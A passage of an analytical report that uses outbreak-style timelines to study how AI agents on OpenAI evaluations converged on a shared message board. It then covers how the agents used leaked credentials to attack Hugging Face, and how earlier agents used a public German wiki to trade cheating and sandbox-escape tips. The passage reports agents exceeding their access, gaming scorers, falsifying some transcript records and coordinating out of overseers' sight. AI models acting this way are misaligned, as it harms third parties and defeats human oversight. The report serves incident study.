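| End of 13 July | About 1,200 in total | About 700 in total |

### How the board filled

The number of agents that had posted grew from 1 to 53 in the first three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. If each new agent had kept recruiting others at that pace, about 2,800 would have posted after six hours, but only 23 more posted in the second three hours. Independent discovery at a constant rate doesn't fit either. It would split the 76 agents about evenly between the two periods, and a split as uneven as 53 to 23 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

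A limited pool of searching agents fits better. Suppose that N agents were already exploring the store, and that a share q of them had still not posted after three hours. If the same share of the remaining agents held out for the next three hours, then:

N × (1 − q) = 53 and N × (1 − q²) = 76

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 + q = 76 ÷ 53, so q is 0.43 and N is about 94. Two counts are only enough to solve for the two unknowns, so this calculation can't test the explanation. But it suggests that the board would have levelled off at about 94 agents without new arrivals. The later growth came largely from agents that joined as OpenAI launched further sets on 10 and 11 July, so that part of the curve partly reflects the launch schedule.

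### Evidence for a shared trigger

The agent that started the main board did not know about the earlier board, which used a different method. Two agents or groups of agents therefore independently found a way to communicate. They had the same kind of task and the same store, which points to a shared trigger.

Wijk and colleagues put the two boards about five hours apart, but the gap depends on what counts as onset. OpenAI's technical report dates the first write to a message board to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before the main board's first message. The founder probably made that write. According to Wijk and colleagues, it discovered that it could create folders in the store seven hours before it used a folder name to ask for help. If its test folders count as the start, the two boards may have begun within about an hour of each other.

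Agents had used message boards in OpenAI's systems since May. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the store with an empty one, which erased the old messages, and evaluations resumed the next day. New boards appeared within about a day. This earlier clean-up resembles restarting agents with empty memories to distinguish a contagious process from a faulty tool. The behaviour returned without the old messages, as a shared trigger would predict.

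However, the test is confounded because the earlier agents may have influenced the model's weights. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it trained while agents were using the earlier boards. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The model could have learned to look for a board, in which case erasing the messages would not have removed the earlier agents' effect.

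### Evidence for transmission

The impossible tasks explain why agents searched the store, but not why so many started posting in the same place just after 23:00. In the transcripts, agents find existing messages, often with great excitement, and then write their own. Without the first post, those agents would have found an empty folder or nothing at all.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* considers four ways agents could have come together on a shared board: they received common task inputs, discovered the board independently, read about it on the public web or learned its location through a hidden channel. The paper concludes that convergence alone cannot distinguish these explanations. For the July board, the transcripts favour independent discovery of the location, because agents found the messages while exploring a store they all used. Their later actions could still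 depend heavily on those messages.

An episode on the board shows how reading transcripts can distinguish invention from copying. At 21:13 on 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one because the main list had become too long. Wijk and colleagues believe that it had the idea independently. A further mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within seven minutes another agent had inspected it and copied the pattern, describing it in its reasoning as a new convention. Judging by the dates alone, each agent could have copied an earlier one, but the transcripts support copying only in the last case.

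### The surge on 11 July

The attack grew out of a request made at about 08:00 on 9 July, when the founder of the main board identified a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. Another agent found some at about 09:40 the next day and posted them. At about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release data it had no permission to see. OpenAI's times for these two events are 09:41 and 04:38, so the two investigations agree to within a few minutes.

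Credentials from Hugging Face's own systems were on the board by 05:04. Participation in the attack climbed rapidly from about 06:00, and the number of new participants peaked between 08:00 and 09:00. The curve looks like a point-source outbreak with exposure at about 05:00 and a typical incubation period of three to four hours, but a broadcast from one agent to hundreds produces the same shape.

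Other records support the broadcast explanation. Of the agents active during the attack, 533 had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and over 90% of them quickly joined. If the 20% starting share also applies to these agents, the number of participants rose from about 107 to at least 480. Many had struggled with impossible tasks for much longer than four hours, and they had started in different batches. Yet they joined within hours of the same discovery, whereas a delay that began with the task would have spread their onsets according to their start times.

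Another event that affected many agents at once could also have lined up their onsets. Large waves of container resets, which returned agents to an earlier state, occurred late on 10 July and early on 11 July. They came at roughly the right time to be a shared trigger, but the agents' recorded reasoning points elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the motives of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour:

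| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the tags in detail. The most common motive came from the agents' shared task, while the assignments came from other agents, which suggests that both the task and the influence of other agents contributed. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to want information about the scorer, and the board gave them a target and a way to reach it.

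Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The 95% interval for that share is wide, about 15% to 49%, and the assignments covered many projects besides the attack. The finding is still direct evidence that messages changed what agents did.

The timing of the surge is also partly unresolved. Wijk and colleagues describe about 100 agents joining in the peak hour, but they also say that hundreds switched to the attack around noon. If first participation peaked at 08:00–09:00, hundreds of agents can't have first joined in a single hour at noon. Many of them may have taken part briefly in the morning and made the attack their main work later. In that case, a curve of first participation would peak several hours before a curve of full commitment.

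### Differences between the two models

The two models seem to have responded differently to the same board. GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly released model, produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the main collection, and the internal research model produced the other 1,074. But Sol agents made up only about 5% of the attackers, or roughly 35 of 700, which suggests an attack rate of about 29% for Sol agents on the board and 62% for the others.

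These rates are rough because the 5% is an estimate and the 700 attackers may include a few from outside that collection. Sol agents may also have had smaller budgets or stopped before the surge. If the difference is real, a model's training affected how readily its agents joined the attack after reading the same messages, much as some people are more susceptible than others to the same virus.

### The missing comparison

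The transcripts can't show how often agents with impossible tasks would have attacked Hugging Face without reading the board, though a few might have. On 13 May, an agent in an unrelated training run used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. OpenAI describes more such activity on 26 May and says it has no evidence of a link to the July incident. Similar behaviour can therefore begin in more than one place, but nobody has published how often it occurs among agents that did not read the July board.

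OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. If it launched at least 20,000, no more than about 6% joined the board. Even if only 30% of those 20,000 had impossible tasks, that would be 6,000 agents, five times as many as joined. An impossible task was therefore probably not enough by itself to make an agent join.

The investigators built a database that links messages to the agents that wrote and read them. An AI model rated each reading from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did. These records resemble the contact histories needed for a hazard model, but they include a reading only if the agent did something substantial with the message. Many readings that had no effect are therefore missing, so estimates of the effect of contact based on these records would be too high.

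### The stop at 01:30

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including agents from two batches that had started at different times. By early that morning, all eleven agents that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone.

A fixed time limit would have stopped the batches at different moments. Wijk and colleagues also found no agents discussing a shared deadline. They think an external process probably killed the agents, but they don't know which one and didn't check the ends of the transcripts to confirm it. OpenAI's table of key events has no entry between 21:06 on 11 July and 06:29 on 12 July.

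Activity fell because so many agents had stopped. Without a record of that, an analyst could credit the end of the outbreak to the wrong cause. New cases would have become rare anyway, because over 90% of the long-standing board users had already joined the attack. Hugging Face then locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and this could look like the decisive measure even though the decline was well under way.

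The board survived, and after 13 July another set of agents rediscovered it and picked up practices from the earlier ones. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that agents involved in the incident had left in the store, and used it to regain administrator access. A curve that ended on 13 July would omit these cases.

### Misreading the resets

The agents on the board misread a curve themselves. They wanted to know when the next container resets would come because they hoped a reset might replace the programs they had to exploit. One agent noticed the interval between two large waves of resets and predicted another wave after a similar interval. It persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the next wave came much later than predicted.

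Two waves give only one interval, so they can't show whether the spacing is regular. Agents had earlier blamed the resets on memory errors but dropped that idea after many reported resets with little memory in use. These reports about the supposed cause were more useful than the spacing of the waves.

### How reliable the times are

The transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They then estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long.

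To check the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 checks, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster, so most checks took place where the method works best. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

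Errors of this size barely change how the surge looks on a curve with hourly bars. They matter more for agents that found the board soon after they started, because the estimates are least reliable near the beginning and end of a transcript. The investigators partly corrected for this by using the recorded creation time of an agent's first post.

The order of events within one agent's transcript is usually more reliable than their estimated times. If an agent reads about the attack and joins it twenty steps later, the transcript shows that order even if both times are an hour off. Comparisons between agents depend much more on the estimated times, so the evidence that agents read the board before joining is stronger than any ranking of agents by the minute they joined.

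Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of agent activity on the board, with resets and early cut-offs causing much of the loss. In a random sample of 100 messages, an AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and probably identified the agent behind another six. Agents also exchanged some messages outside the board. They had falsified some of the recorded actions or results in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

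For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. They would also have exaggerated the share of board users that joined the attack, because OpenAI had selected them partly based on whether the users had joined.

AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. One of them left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. That behaviour was very rare, so this error rate is weak evidence about the accuracy of the count of 700 attackers. That count also came from an AI classifier, though, and Wijk and colleagues give no error rate for it.

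### When people noticed

OpenAI's account shows that staff saw parts of the problem weeks before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | First known post on a message board in OpenAI's software store |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a board |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run that uses the store as a board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
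| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that the store has been compromised |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reports unusual activity at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the connection |

The detection delay depends on what counts as detection. Staff saw an agent use a board about two weeks after the first known post, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July. OpenAI's involvement in the attack was discovered about nine days after the first unauthorised data access, when Hugging Face had already cut off the agents.

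New activity in OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert of 19 July, which did not detect the attack directly. Responders began to stop the running evaluations about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials.

### The DSEWiki episode

Before the July incident, OpenAI agents had also used DSEWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a public message board. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found agents sharing tips there on cheating and hacking. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names they gave themselves.

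The programmer Simon Willison gives a timeline of the activity:

| Date in 2026 | Activity |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on a wiki page |
| 24 May | Agents start posting collections of links on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices and cleans up |
| 16 June | Start of a week with about 13,000 edits |
| 22 June | Activity falls to zero |
| 1–2 July | A last flurry of edits on a different topic |

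News reports disagree about how long the episode lasted, probably because they define its onset differently. Ars Technica gives six weeks, which fits the 39 days from the first posts on 24 May to 2 July. Fortune gives roughly two months, which is closer to the 52 days from 11 May. The technology site tbreak describes the 11 May edits as attempts and the 24 May edit as the first successful one.

The date of detection is also disputed. The moderator began removing the posts on 2 June, nine days after they started, but The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August. The moderator may have seen only spam, while the researchers recognised the accounts as OpenAI agents. At OpenAI, too, someone had seen the activity long before anyone understood it.

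A wiki's revision history records when each edit was made, so it can be used to plot edits over time. The plot would peak steeply, since about 13,000 edits came in a single week. But much of that peak could come from agents that had already joined, and some of the edits were backup copies of pages that the moderator might delete. An epidemic curve would need the time of each agent's first edit instead.

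The 3,700 names, which average about five messages each, are a rough substitute for a count of agents, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. If most names first appeared during the peak week, the peak would at least reflect new participants rather than a few busy ones.

Even then, the revision history would not show what an agent had read before it posted, or which agents read the wiki without editing it. A large batch of agents with the same difficult tasks could have produced the June peak, and so could a few useful posts that attracted many readers. The sudden fall to zero on 22 June is also ambiguous. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, which would make the fall an external stop like the one on 12 July. OpenAI's launch and shutdown records could show whether he is right, and its transcripts could show which agents had read the wiki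 before they first posted.
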